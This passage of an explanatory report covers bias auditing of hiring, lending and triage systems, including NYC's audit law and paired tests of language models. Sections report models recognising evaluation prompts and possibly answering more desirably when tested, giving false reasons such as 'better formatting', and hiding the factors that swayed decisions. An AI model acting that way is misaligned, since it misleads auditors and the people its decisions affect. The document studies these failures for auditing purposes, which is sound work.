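The correction reduced the number of positions with adverse impact on Black applicants from 136 to 82. The researchers use the corrected figures for their main results, but note that the uncorrected ones may matter just as much in enforcement, because the EEOC can choose which employers to investigate.

These positions received 25.87% of all applications from Black people, and 30.7% of Black applicants applied to at least one. If the models had recommended Black applicants for these positions at the same rate as the most selected group, another 11,513 applications would have passed. The equivalent figure for Asian applicants is higher, at 29,320, because many more Asian people applied.

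Grouping positions by occupation would have hidden most of this adverse impact. In computing and mathematical jobs, the combined ratio for Black applicants was 0.81, above the 0.8 threshold, although 16.7% of the 48 positions tested showed adverse impact. The combined ratio fell below 0.8 only in architecture and engineering, where it was 0.65 for Black applicants and 0.79 for Asian applicants, based on just eight and ten positions respectively.

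Software can do all of this arithmetic once somebody has the records. The same data and formula produced both the clean result and the troubling one, depending on which applications a person decided to count together. Bommasani and colleagues based that decision on the purpose of the guidelines, which was to find out whether one employer discriminates in filling a job. A program could try every possible grouping, but a person would still have to say which gaps matter, because some groupings produce gaps that nobody's treatment caused, as the second warehouse example shows. The health-care study also depended on what its researchers chose to compare.

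The study can't explain why the company's precautions fell short, because the researchers did not see how pymetrics developed its models. One possibility is that a model with balanced results on a test sample loses that balance when a different mix of people applies.

It also can't show whether the rejected applicants would have done the jobs well, or whether pymetrics could have built an equally useful model with smaller gaps. A regulator can open an investigation without knowing either, but both would matter in deciding whether an employer broke the law. Results from games also may not apply to résumé screeners.

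### When most applicants' race is unknown

About 60% of the applicants in the pymetrics data had no recorded race. Bommasani and colleagues did not try to guess it, and they expect their figures to understate the problem. Some applicants with no recorded race must have applied to positions with adverse impact, and many positions had too few applicants of known race to test.

This is probably right about the total number of people affected, but the ratio for any one position could be higher or lower, because people who withhold their race may do better or worse than people who state it. Gerchick and colleagues calculate how far missing answers could move a result by assuming that every applicant of unknown race belongs to the group in question, first as if the software had rejected them all and then as if it had selected them all.

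Suppose the finance job had another 200 applicants of unknown race. If all of them were Black and the software rejected them all, the Black selection rate would be 450 out of 1,200, or 37.5%. If it selected them all, the rate would be 650 out of 1,200, or 54.2%. With a White rate of 60%, the impact ratio could range from 0.63 to 0.90. Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge that these assumptions are extreme, but they show that even a modest number of missing race entries can make a clear failure uncertain.

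### People whom every employer rejects

The list for the résumé screener included the risk that one product shuts the same person out of many jobs. An impact ratio can miss this because the people affected may have no race, sex or age in common. Detecting it requires records from multiple employers, such as those of a vendor that serves many of them.

To measure it, Bommasani and colleagues counted the people who were not recommended for any position they applied to, and compared this with the number expected if each decision were independent. If two employers each reject 40% of applicants independently, 16% of the people who apply to both will be rejected by both. If both employers use the same model, 40% will be.

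Of the people who applied to four positions, 10% received no recommendation. If decisions had been independent and every position had rejected 41.8% of its applicants, the average in the data, only about 3% would have received none. This comparison is rough because rejection rates varied, but the researchers calculated their baseline from each position's actual rate, and the observed share exceeded it for every number of applications. Among people who applied to ten positions, 4% received no recommendation. Rejections did fit the independent baseline in an earlier experiment that the researchers analysed, which had sent invented applications to 108 large American companies, most of which did not share a single vendor.

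Few people in the pymetrics data were assessed by exactly the same model at two employers. More often, different models produced similar outcomes because they scored the same game results. The company stored each person's results and reused them for any application in the next 330 days, so one poor session could hurt several applications.

The researchers also asked pymetrics to run a random sample of applicants through 495 of its models, which gave usable results for 939 people. Even the least successful person passed 52 models. Because nobody applies for every job, the researchers also limited the simulation to positions connected to the ones people had chosen. Applicants then needed 25 applications to bring their chance of being rejected every time below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

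### Software that searches for subgroups

A gap may also affect a narrower group that the analyst did not know to compare, such as Hispanic men or women over 50. Several tools calculate results for many such combinations of characteristics, but they differ in how much they leave to the user. Google's What-If Tool lets people divide their data into groups and shows the results for each, but it does not flag gaps that might be a problem. Aequitas displays every measure and colours the suspicious ones red. AI Fairness 360 is a library of measures for programmers.

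Besides selection rates, these tools usually calculate, for each group, the share of decisions that are correct, the share of qualified people accepted and the share of unqualified people accepted. These measures are closer to what many people mean by fairness, but they require a record of who was really qualified. An employer can see how well the people it hired do the job, but has no comparable information about those it rejected.

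Comparing many subgroups can flag differences that are due to chance. Law, Malik and colleagues (2020), in *The Impact of Presentation Style on Human-In-The-Loop Detection of Algorithmic Bias*, studied an imaginary model that sorted employees into three performance classes. Their software calculated ten measures for each subgroup, so ten combinations of sex and ethnicity would give 100. It compared each subgroup with everyone outside it and flagged any difference with a p-value below 0.05. Without correction for multiple comparisons, 100 measures would produce about five flags by chance alone.

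Someone therefore has to review the flags, and the study tested whether how the software presents them affects that review. Sixteen people used two versions of the tool and marked the measures they thought deserved further investigation. One version showed all the measures for each subgroup and highlighted the flagged ones in yellow. In one example, the model recognised none of the top-performing Hispanic men but 85% of the top performers among other men. The other version showed a ranked list of only the flagged measures, and users could click the subgroup's name to see the rest.

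Participants often wanted to investigate measures that the software had not flagged, but they gave these less attention when they used the list, even though the information was one click away. A list of flags is meant to help people decide where to look first, but it can also limit what they look at. The researchers suggest using lists when there are many measures and missing some is acceptable, and highlighting when there are few measures and completeness matters. Neither suits an auditor who has thousands of measures and must not miss any, a case the researchers describe as under-examined.

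This was a small laboratory study with an invented scenario. It recorded what people chose to look into, not how many real faults they found. Still, it gives auditors a reason to read at least a sample of the results that a tool leaves out of its report.

### New York City's audit law

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated tools to hire or promote people to commission an independent "bias audit" every year, publish a summary on their websites and notify candidates. The audit must report selection rates and impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. It does not have to cover disability or age. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool.

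Few employers have published audits. Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours searching and by early November 2024 had found 44 reports containing 116 audits. The reports covered about 2% of the Fortune 500, although an industry report found that more than 98% of those companies use applicant-tracking software, which often includes automated screening. An earlier study, *Null Compliance* (2024), found 13 different audit reports.

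Many of the missing audits may be legal. The law covers a tool only if it replaces human discretion or "substantially assists" it, which the city's rules limit to three situations: the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Consumer Reports' *New Research* notes that companies decide for themselves whether their use fits this description. An employer that treats the software's score as one factor among several can conclude that the law does not apply. As a result, an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer has broken the law or is outside its scope, and *Null Compliance* takes its title from this situation.

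Gerchick and colleagues found at least one impact ratio below 0.8 in 53% of the published audits. All of these low ratios came from comparisons that involved race, not sex alone. In the earlier, smaller collection, 96% of the ratios were above 0.8. The two findings are compatible because each report in that collection contained about 30 ratios, so a 4% rate of low ratios amounts to roughly one per report. Some of the low ratios could be due to chance, since some groups are tiny and the law doesn't require a significance test.

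Judging any particular employer from these figures is harder. The law lets auditors combine data from different employers and jobs, so a company can rely on an audit that contains few or none of its own decisions. Gerchick and colleagues could not identify the job in 62% of the audits, and they found many identical results in different employers' reports. Bommasani and colleagues also criticize combining data, since the city's worked example appears to merge all of it. The pymetrics figures would have looked acceptable under that method.

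Some audits used no data from real applicants. The law permits "test data" when there are too few real decisions, and 16% of the reports relied on it. One audit generated its applicants' scores with a random-number function, which would make almost any tool look fair.

For tools that produce a score, the law bases the impact ratio on the share of each group that scored above the median, but employers may use a much higher cutoff. Suppose two groups of equal size each have half their members above the median, while 30% of one group and 10% of the other reach the top fifth. The official impact ratio would be 1.0, but if the employer interviews only the top fifth, the ratio of the two groups' interview rates is 0.33.

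Missing demographic data affected 83% of the audits. Among those that disclosed how many people were missing, Gerchick and colleagues found that 70% of the impact ratios could have fallen below 0.8 under their extreme assumption, and 28% under the milder assumption that the missing applicants had the same demographic mix as the rest. Some auditors and vendors nevertheless made sweeping claims about their results. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases".

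Enforcement has been weak too. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied mainly on complaints. The State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, reviewed the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025 and judged its enforcement "ineffective", according to the law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The Comptroller's staff made test calls about automated hiring tools to the city's hotline, and 75% never reached the department.

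The department had also examined 32 companies' published audits and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same audits and found at least 17 potential cases. Even if some of those 17 turned out not to be violations, the department's reviewers probably missed most of the problems in the audits. They had not used the department's own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

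The department accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations, and agreed to question employers and ask for demonstrations of their tools where appropriate. *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), by the law firm WilmerHale, reports that the department has since gained a new commissioner, more staff and a research and analytics division. Fines can reach $1,500 per violation per day, so ignoring the law could become expensive. Better enforcement would produce more audits, but as long as the rules allow auditors to pool data from different jobs and employers, a published ratio of 0.95 could still hide results like those for the finance job above.

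## Testing with paired inputs that differ only by group

The records for the finance job above show a gap between White and Black applicants, but they don't show whether a rejected Black applicant would have passed with a White applicant's name. A paired test can show this by giving a system inputs that are identical except for a sign of group membership and comparing the results.

Economists developed the method to study human employers. In an experiment published in 2004, Bertrand and Mullainathan sent invented résumés to employers in Boston and Chicago. Résumés with distinctively White names received 50% more callbacks than those with distinctively Black names.

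### How the test works

An auditor first chooses a base case, such as a résumé for a particular job. Cases near the cutoff are the most useful, because a résumé that the software would pass or reject under any name can't reveal a bias. The auditor then makes copies that differ only in a name, or in a descriptor such as "Black man". A model might associate a single name with a particular celebrity, so a good test uses several names for each group and puts every name on every base case. If the system compares applicants side by side, the auditor has to randomise or balance the order, since models often favour whoever comes first. Finally, the auditor repeats the comparison over many base cases and calculates the average difference and its uncertainty.

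Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, used 6,006 real American job postings and four pairs of invented applicants for each, which makes 24,024 pairs. They told each language model to act as a hiring manager and answer "yes" or "no" to a phone interview. The oldest model, GPT-3.5-turbo from 2023, gave both applicants the same answer in 22,628 pairs. In 953 pairs it accepted only the applicant with a White-sounding name, and in 443 only the one with a Black-sounding name. The gap is therefore:

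(953 − 443) / 24,024 = 2.12 percentage points

Pairs with two identical answers favour neither group, so the usual significance test, McNemar's test, uses only the other 1,396. If the model treated both groups alike, these pairs would split about evenly, and the two counts would typically differ by about 37, the square root of 1,396, but they differed by 510. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true gaps compatible with the data, is 1.82 to 2.43 points.

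### What it can show and what it misses

Real applicants differ in their qualifications, so a gap in recorded decisions may reflect those differences. In a paired test the qualifications are the same, so a reliable difference must come from the words the auditor changed. The test needs no data on real applicants' race, and an employer can run it before anyone applies. An auditor can also use it on single decisions. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* reports that the shifts measured in individual decisions added up to the disparity in the whole population. A simpler score based on ratios detected biased decisions poorly because it ignored how close each decision was to the cutoff.

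A paired test misses disparities that arise from real differences between groups. The health-care tool did not use race as an input, so changing a patient's race would not have changed the score. Changing a candidate's name would not have changed a score based on pymetrics's games either. A screener that penalises career gaps could treat a man and a woman with the same gap identically and still reject more women. *PopResume* (2026) separates effects that act through qualifications from those that act through proxies such as names and addresses, and describes cases where effects cancel out and hide discrimination.

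Names are also an imprecise signal. *AgentFairBench* (Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues, 2026) found that its test names almost always conveyed the intended race, but that impressions of social class varied along with race. A difference in how a system treats two names may therefore be partly a response to class.

Removing names doesn't remove every clue to a person's background either. Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Beyond the Name*, gave nine models 620 résumés that stated the same language skills and differed only in a section on community activities and interests. The models identified the intended ethnic background 76% of the time on average. They were always right when the clues were explicit, but with faint clues accuracy ranged from 9% to 69% depending on the model. But when the models scored the résumés for suitability, any common effect of ethnic background was below 0.13 points out of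 100.

Even a clear difference does not settle whether the treatment is unjust. Participants in *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* (2026) disagreed on this about the same cases.

### A test in hiring, lending and triage

Paired tests of language models have produced conflicting results, sometimes for the same model. *FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) lists eight earlier studies. Two found that models favoured women or ethnic minorities, four found the opposite, and two had mixed results.

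Lukk suspected the form of the question was responsible, and gave 14 models invented requests for financial help. The models favoured minority claimants when rating requests one at a time, but ranked some minority groups lower when comparing requests side by side. When the models divided $10,000 among several claimants, the racial gap was $36 if the requests differed only in the names. The gap was $121 if the requests also described different situations, which made the test less obvious.

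Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, examined whether this reversal also happens in hiring, lending and medical triage. They took 36 fictional cases from AgentFairBench: 12 résumés, 12 credit files and 12 descriptions of emergency patients. They tested each case with 40 different names, five for each combination of sex and racial group, using four racial groups. Five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, rated each case from 1 to 5, made a yes-or-no decision on it, and ranked cases in sets of four, with ties allowed. Vohra and Ravikiran made 40,726 requests in total, including those for follow-up experiments.

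The researchers planned 36 comparisons of Black, Hispanic and Asian names with White names, and of women's names with men's, across each field and format. None showed a significant gap after the Benjamini–Hochberg correction. The reversal did not appear either.

The data do contain weak evidence of a preference for applicants with Black names. In hiring, models rated them 0.047 points higher than applicants with White names (interval 0.002 to 0.092), about half the 0.090 points that Lukk had found for requests for aid. Four of the five models showed a gap in this direction, and lending ratings showed a gap of similar size. Vohra and Ravikiran therefore describe the advantage as below their threshold for significance rather than as zero. In yes-or-no hiring decisions, the gap was 0.2 percentage points, with an interval that included zero.

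Being listed first moved a candidate up 0.11 places in the ranking. On a standardised scale, this effect was 0.094, compared with 0.049 for the largest effect of race or sex. The estimates are too imprecise to establish that position matters more, but an audit that always listed White applicants first could easily have mistaken the effect of position for racial bias.

### Do models know that they are being tested?

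Lukk cites evidence that models often recognise evaluations and then give more socially desirable answers. If so, a model might recognise four identical résumés under four names as a test. Vohra and Ravikiran compared such sets with three other kinds. In the first, the applications differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood. In the second, the disguised sets, the applications also differed in quality, but each racial group appeared equally often at each quality level and position across the whole experiment. The third kind, the placebo sets, looked like the disguised ones, but all four names came from the same group. In a new session, the researchers showed each model its earlier request and asked what it was for, either with a list of options or as an open question.

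| What differed among the four applications | Sets that models ranked as ties | Called a bias test, from a list | Called a bias test, in the model's own words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name only, one per racial group | 100% | 100% | 89% |
| Hobby or neighbourhood only | 100% | 100% | 89% |
| Quality and racial group (disguised) | 0% | 70% | 2% |
| Quality only (placebo) | 0% | 74% | 5% |

The models recognised the obvious test almost every time. They tied the applicants, but they also tied applicants who differed only in a hobby, so the ties do not show that they were hiding a preference. A tie was a sensible answer because the instructions allowed it and the applications were otherwise identical. These sets therefore cannot show whether a model would favour anyone in a less artificial comparison, and all of the study's findings on rankings come from the disguised sets.

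The list of options was also misleading. Models chose "a test of fairness" from it for 74% of the placebo sets, even though these contained no difference in race or sex. The models' own descriptions suggest that the disguise mostly worked.

### What a null result rules out

Finding no gap means little unless we know how large a gap the test could have detected. If an auditor had given GPT-3.5-turbo only 100 of Gao and colleagues' pairs, about six would have produced different answers for the two applicants. Perhaps four would have favoured the White applicant and two the Black applicant, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

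The detection limit is usually defined as the smallest true gap that a test would find 80% of the time. It is about 2.8 times the standard error, which is the typical size of a chance error in the estimate. For those 100 pairs, the limit would be about 6.7 percentage points, so the auditor would probably miss the real gap of 2.12 points and might declare the model fair. Reliably finding a 2.12-point gap would take about 1,000 pairs.

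In Vohra and Ravikiran's hiring rankings, the first detection limit for a gap between Black and White names was 0.25 places, nearly four times the largest racial gap Lukk had found in rankings (0.067 places). They then added 3,000 ranking requests and could rule out a gap above 0.052 places. They disclose that they decided to add the requests after seeing the first result. In lending and triage, the limits stayed at 0.132 and 0.232 places, so the study could have missed a gap as large as Lukk's there.

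They also planted artificial disparities in the triage rankings to see whether their analysis would recover them. It estimated a planted disparity of 0.50 as 0.48 and one of 0.25 as 0.19. Planted disparities of 0.05 and 0.10 gave estimates of 0.03 and 0.08, with intervals that included zero. The method clearly works for large gaps, but this check supports it least at the sizes in dispute. When the researchers reran Lukk's requests for aid on their five models, both effects were in the original direction, but neither was distinguishable from zero.

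They do not treat the result as proof that any deployed system is fair, for several reasons. Names were the only signal of race and sex, and a model might respond differently to dialect or a photograph. Twelve fictional cases per field is a small sample. The prompts were short, and four of the five models answered without reasoning first. Lukk's design also required models to rank without ties, which may account for part of the original reversal.

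### Where gaps do appear

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, give a reason to doubt results from short prompts. When they gave models a résumé and a simple instruction not to discriminate, they found almost no gap between groups. They then added details a real employer might include, such as the company's name, location and a description of its culture from its careers page. In some tests they also told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Gaps in interview rates reached 12 percentage points, always in favour of Black and female candidates. For Mistral Small 24B, company details alone raised the racial gap from 2 to 11 points.

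The effect was hard to predict. Three leading commercial models favoured Black candidates by 6 to 9 points when the prompt included details about Meta and the models answered only "yes" or "no". Asking them to reason first removed the gap, and adding the top-10% rule brought it back. Vohra and Ravikiran tested newer models, which may behave better, but did not try prompts like these.

The difficulty of the decision matters too. In *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch*, Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked eleven models to assign one of five priority levels to invented emergency calls. They wrote 15 pairs of calls, each in English and Mandarin. The two versions in each pair differed in whether a person had a Muslim name or Islamic dress, whether someone was a man or a woman, or whether the caller described a suspect as a Black man. Each model classified each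 version 30 times in each language, giving 19,800 answers.

For six violent incidents in progress, such as a stabbing, the two versions differed by an average of 0.015 levels. For the other nine, which were more ambiguous, such as an abandoned bag or a man loitering near a monument, the average was 0.207 levels. All 34 differences of half a level or more came from these nine incidents. This makes sense because the description of a stabbing leaves little doubt about the right level, so other details are less likely to influence it.

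The direction of the effect also varied. In English, a sign that the person was Muslim raised the priority of the abandoned bag case by 0.385 levels but lowered the priority of the man at the monument case by 0.233. The decrease came mostly from large reductions by a few models. When a caller reported being followed home, describing the follower as a Black man lowered the priority by 0.220 levels. Averaging these results would hide much of the bias, as combining the warehouse and finance jobs did.

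The gaps also differed by language. The average gap between male and female versions was 0.079 levels in English and 0.154 in Mandarin, while the gap for race was 0.109 in English and 0.055 in Mandarin. Across all the calls, the two languages were almost the same, at 0.133 for English and 0.128 for Mandarin. An agency that tested a system only in English would have missed about half of the gender gap that Mandarin speakers might face.

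These figures come from 15 scripts and may not apply to emergency calls in general. The 30 repetitions used ten different openings and closings around the same call, so they show how stable an answer is but not how a model would handle a different incident. The averages also don't account for direction, so random variation can only raise them.

Results depend on the model as well as the case. Of the 14 models Gao and colleagues tested, only GPT-3.5-turbo favoured White applicants. Of the other 13, all from 2024 or later, seven significantly favoured Black applicants after a correction for multiple tests, by 0.6 to 3.0 points. Two more did so only before the correction, and four showed no clear gap. The gap in OpenAI's models went from 2.12 points in favour of White applicants in 2023 to 0.61 in favour of Black applicants in 2024, and the 2026 model showed no clear gap. Results for sex were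 similar, with GPT-3.5-turbo favouring men by 1.92 points and ten of the 12 newer models tested favouring women.

Gao and colleagues suggest that changes to the later stages of model training explain the reversal. With only one model from 2023, it is hard to separate the effect of age from that model's peculiarities. Either way, an employer who relies on a test of last year's model may be wrong about the direction of bias in the current one.

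### Teams of models

Some systems have several models discuss a case before deciding. In *Disparity Laundering*, Wang, Wang and Yang (2026) built teams of five copies of the same model to make triage decisions for 120 real emergency cases. They tested five models and four arrangements of which team members could read each other's answers. The versions of each case differed only in the patient's stated race.

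In all 20 combinations of model and arrangement, the team assigned the Black version of a patient a slightly more urgent level on average than the White version, by 0.019 to 0.069 levels on a five-level scale. A gap of 0.05 is equivalent to moving one patient in 20 by one level. The researchers ran each combination three times, and 57 of the 60 runs showed a gap in this direction, while the other three showed none. Every team would still have passed a check of average accuracy, because the average error relative to the urgency levels in the hospital's records differed by at most 0.044 levels between the Black and White versions.

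The team members shared the bias, so discussion did not cancel it. In one case, three of the five members initially rated the Black version more urgent and two rated the two versions equally. After one round of discussion, those two had joined the majority. Removing every mention of race before the final step barely changed the result, since the earlier members' urgency levels already reflected race. Telling each member to correct its own bias widened the gap in 17 of the 20 combinations.

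Wang, Wang and Yang argue that more urgent care for Black patients takes limited emergency resources from other patients and exposes some people to unnecessary tests, though such care may sound harmless or even like a useful correction.

Their result seems to conflict with that of Vohra and Ravikiran, who found no racial gap in triage ratings and could have detected one of about 0.03 points on their five-point scale. Sample size therefore probably doesn't fully explain the disagreement. The studies also used different models and different cases, and one stated the patient's race outright while the other used names. Nobody has yet varied these factors one at a time.

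### Can anyone find bias by reading a model's reasons?

In these experiments, reading the explanations that many systems write with their decisions mostly failed to reveal bias, though it would be much easier than running thousands of pairs. Karvonen and Marks searched models' explanations for words about race and gender, and also had GPT-4o review them, in settings where they had already measured a significant gap. Neither method found any mention of race or gender. They also examined 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the candidate's apparent race or sex changed, and its written reasoning never mentioned either. Wang, Wang and Yang found the same in triage. In 62 paired runs where the two versions of a patient received different urgency levels, none of the 1,983 written rationales mentioned race.

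The reasons models give for their choices can be false. In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) gave models pairs of equally qualified applicants and the option to choose neither. Some models chose one anyway and cited "better formatting" even though the formatting was similar. A recruiter who read that explanation would have no reason to suspect anything.

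Bias in a model's reasoning and bias in its answer are only loosely related. Rajwal, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Do Biased Models Have Biased Thoughts?*, measured both in five models and found correlations below 0.6 in most cases. Asking another model to judge whether a decision relied on bias has also worked poorly. *Bridging Fairness and Explainability* (2025) found this less reliable in hate-speech detection than methods that calculate which input words influenced the result.

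A system's written reasons are more useful after a paired test has found a difference in its decisions. The automated search in *Biases in the Blind Spot* has a language model read 30 inputs and suggest features that might sway a decision. For each feature, it writes one version of an input that emphasises the feature and another that removes it, and runs a paired test on hundreds or thousands of inputs. Where decisions change, a model checks whether the explanations cite the feature as a reason. The tool reports a feature as an unstated bias if the effect is significant and no more than 30% of those explanations cite it.

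The researchers applied this to seven models in hiring, lending and university admissions. In hiring, five models had an unstated preference for women, and five had one for applicants with signs of Black identity, mostly by 3 to 5 percentage points. The search also found preferences that earlier work on the same data had not tested for, such as a preference for formal writing in loan applications. One model approved loans 3.7 percentage points more often when a sentence identified the applicant as belonging to a minority religion. In one pair, the model's explanation for one version treated the applicant's debts as a decisive problem, while its explanation for the other treated them as outweighed by good credit. A reader would have to see both explanations to notice the double standard, because each would look reasonable alone.

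To test the tool, the researchers told a model to apply certain biases secretly. The search found 34 of 40, a sensitivity of 85%. It missed the other six because the checker misclassified ordinary financial language as a mention of the bias. Two of the researchers also labelled 100 explanations by hand, and the checker's labels matched their joint verdict 84% of the time.

Mentioning an applicant's race is not proof of bias either. Grok 4.1 Fast often commented on applicants' likely race, but in lending it sometimes added that this was "noted but irrelevant". A reader who searched for such remarks could suspect the model that was most open about noticing race and clear the others.

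### Checks that make a paired test credible

Each group has to receive the same base cases, even in a smaller follow-up test. Vohra and Ravikiran accidentally broke this rule when they tried a different wording of their instructions. Black names seemed to lose 0.32 rating points, but those names were on weaker applications, which averaged 2.96 under the original wording, compared with 3.39 for the applications with White names. On shared applications, the new wording had an effect of 0.01 points.

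The gap between groups also needs a fair comparison with random variation. In an early draft, Morla and colleagues divided the difference between the highest and lowest of six groups' scores by the difference between two runs of the same case. The ratio was about 2.4, which they interpreted as a substantial disparity. But the range of six random numbers is usually larger than the difference between two, so the expected ratio is about 2.25 even with no bias. Placebo groups, where any gap is a false alarm, help catch such mistakes, and so do planted disparities.

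A test should use the same response format as the deployed system. When models had to choose one of two résumés, Chen and Xiao found an apparent impact ratio of 0.39 for minority applicants, far below the four-fifths threshold. When they allowed ties, seven of the nine models tied at least 94% of pairs and the gap disappeared. They attribute the low ratio to the order and content of the résumés rather than applicants' backgrounds. Forced-choice results still matter to employers whose systems must rank every applicant. In that setting, Castleman and colleagues found that several models chose White men least often among equally qualified applicants.

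An auditor should test the whole system with the employer's actual prompt, every language applicants use and plenty of borderline cases, and compare its final decisions. Choosing the main comparison before collecting data prevents the auditor from picking the most striking of many results. Publishing the detection limit lets readers see how large a gap could remain undetected. If the supplier replaces the model or the employer rewrites the prompt, someone has to run the test again.

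## Searching for harms nobody listed

A paired test can only find a bias that somebody thought to test for. *Everyday Algorithm Auditing* (Shen, DeVos and colleagues, 2021) describes a product team that spent many months finding and reducing gender and racial bias in its image-captioning software. After release, the team learned that the software also labelled mosques and synagogues as "churches".

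An open-ended search looks for faults without deciding in advance what they are. Someone tries a system in many ways, notices something odd and works out whether it is part of a pattern. Ordinary users do this while using a product. Companies and researchers organise it as red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a system produce harmful output to find its faults. Auditing agents automate a version of this search.

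### How users found a fault in Twitter's image cropping

In September 2020, a PhD student named Colin Madland tweeted that Zoom's video software seemed not to recognise a Black colleague's face. He attached a wide screenshot of them both. Twitter automatically cropped wide images to make previews, and the preview showed only Madland, who has lighter skin. He swapped the two halves of the picture and posted it again, but the preview still showed only him.

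Another user put Mitch McConnell, a White senator, at one end of a very long image and Barack Obama at the other, and the preview showed McConnell whichever end he was on. Somebody suggested that the cause might be the color of their ties, red for McConnell and blue for Obama, but the preview still showed McConnell after a user swapped them. Others varied the background, the contrast and the number of people, and some tried cartoon characters and dogs.

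These were improvised paired tests. Swapping the halves ruled out position as the explanation, and swapping the ties ruled out their colour, at least for those photographs. But a few dozen images can't show how often a fault occurs, especially since people are more likely to share striking results. *Participation and Division of Labor in User-Driven Algorithm Audits* (Li, Kingsley and colleagues, 2023) reports that the users' work prompted researchers to measure the algorithm's racial and gender disparities systematically.

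Twitter said it had tested the algorithm for bias before using it. The company apologised and explained that the algorithm kept the part of a picture most likely to draw people's eyes. In May 2021 Twitter stopped using the algorithm and let users post pictures in any standard shape.

Shen and colleagues call this user-driven auditing "everyday" auditing and divide it into four phases. Somebody notices a problem, usually by accident, tells other people, they propose and test explanations, and ideally the company fixes the fault. Many audits stop early. In January 2019, a user had noticed that the same algorithm cropped out the heads of both women, but neither man, in a picture of four AI researchers. Few people joined in, they did little testing, and Twitter did not change the algorithm. The people who started the two audits had similarly large followings, and Shen and colleagues leave open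 why the responses differed.

Publicity is a poor guide to whether a fault is real. Business owners on Yelp, a review site, suspected it of hiding good reviews of companies that refused to buy advertising. Their campaign led to almost 700 lawsuits, but the lawsuits failed and the campaign never proved the bias. Users of Booking.com attracted little attention when they showed that a hotel given the lowest mark on every question still scored 2.5 out of 10, but the site eventually lowered its minimum score to 1.

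Shen and colleagues found 15 such audits, starting from well-known ones and searching the news and social media for more. These cases show that users can find faults that companies miss, but not how often they do. Nobody knows how many faults users saw and never reported, or never recognised as faults.

### Who does which part of the work

Li and colleagues analysed 17,984 tweets from four audits, including the one of Twitter's cropping. The second audit was of ImageNet Roulette, an art project that let people upload photographs and see how software trained on a well-known image collection labelled them, often offensively. The third was of Portrait AI, an app that made photographs look like old European paintings and made people of colour look White. The fourth was of Apple Card, a credit card that, according to some customers, gave husbands much higher limits than their wives.

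The researchers labelled 1,800 tweets by the job that each one did, and trained software to label the rest, with 88% accuracy:

| What the tweet did | Twitter cropping | ImageNet Roulette | Portrait AI | Apple Card |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed an explanation or a test | 5.7% | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.3% |
| Gave evidence | 9.7% | 52.4% | 72.5% | 3.7% |
| Spread news or brought in other people | 4.7% | 30.6% | 17.6% | 85.1% |
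| Put the fault in a social or technical context | 8.1% | 3.3% | 1.1% | 10.6% |
| Reacted, usually with emotion | 69.2% | 13.3% | 8.1% | 0.3% |

Only about 15% of the tweets about Twitter's cropping proposed or tested an explanation, though that is still some 1,700 tweets. In each of the four audits, at most 14% of people posted more than once. The people who posted most were rarely the ones whose posts spread furthest. In three of the audits, only one account ranked in the top ten on both measures.

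Li and colleagues argue that short, angry tweets matter because they attract journalists, who put pressure on companies. This is plausible, but four prominent cases can't establish it. Portrait AI had the largest share of evidence and the weakest response, an apology in the app's description for training it mostly on portraits of Europeans. That share is misleading, though, because many people posted their portraits without trying to test anything.

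The evidence in the Apple Card case was mostly personal accounts. The programmer David Heinemeier Hansson reported that his credit limit was 20 times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns. New York's financial regulator investigated and found no illegal discrimination against women, but a critic faulted its methods. Users can't separate the effect of sex from differences in credit history by comparing a few couples' limits. They would need records of many applicants, which they don't have.

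### What companies do with users' findings

Deng, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities for User-Engaged Algorithm Auditing in Industry Practice*, interviewed 12 people at nine technology companies who had involved users in testing AI products. Most had also tested products within their own teams and found that colleagues had the same blind spots. One team had tried to judge its recommendation system from the viewpoint of invented users, including Black artists, but realised that these characters only reflected what the team already imagined. Some interviewees also wanted users' own words to help persuade colleagues that a problem was worth fixing.

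Finding the right users was difficult. One American company with few Asian employees struggled to recruit people from Japan and Korea to check its labels for the sea between the two countries, which disagree about the sea's name. Half of the interviewees relied heavily on personal networks or existing contacts with users, so they had trouble reaching groups that their teams did not already know.

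Interpreting the reports was also hard. When companies pay crowdworkers to label data, they usually keep the majority's answer and discard the rest, but in a search for bias, the one person who objects may be the only member of the affected group. Managers, however, wanted numbers, and when one practitioner offered "a complex story" instead of the percentage of users who were unhappy, a product manager called it "distracting and counterproductive".

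Eight of the 12 said that companies prioritize some users' problems over others'. One expected the business team to put a complaint from researchers at a major institution ahead of the same complaint from a single community-college user, saying it was "all about [the] yelling power". Which faults a company fixes may therefore depend as much on who complains as on how serious the faults are. Six worried about bad publicity, which makes companies reluctant to let users run audits themselves.

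### Guided searches and public contests

To make users' searches more productive, Deng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *WeAudit*, built a website for auditing image generators and had 45 students use it to test one, Stable Diffusion. The site shows the results of two prompts side by side and has a form where users report what they saw, whom it could harm and what a better result would look like. The students wrote 164 reports, 74% of which compared the results of different prompts. One student saw nothing wrong with the pictures of "Pakistani people" until they appeared beside those of "Indian people", which were of much higher quality.

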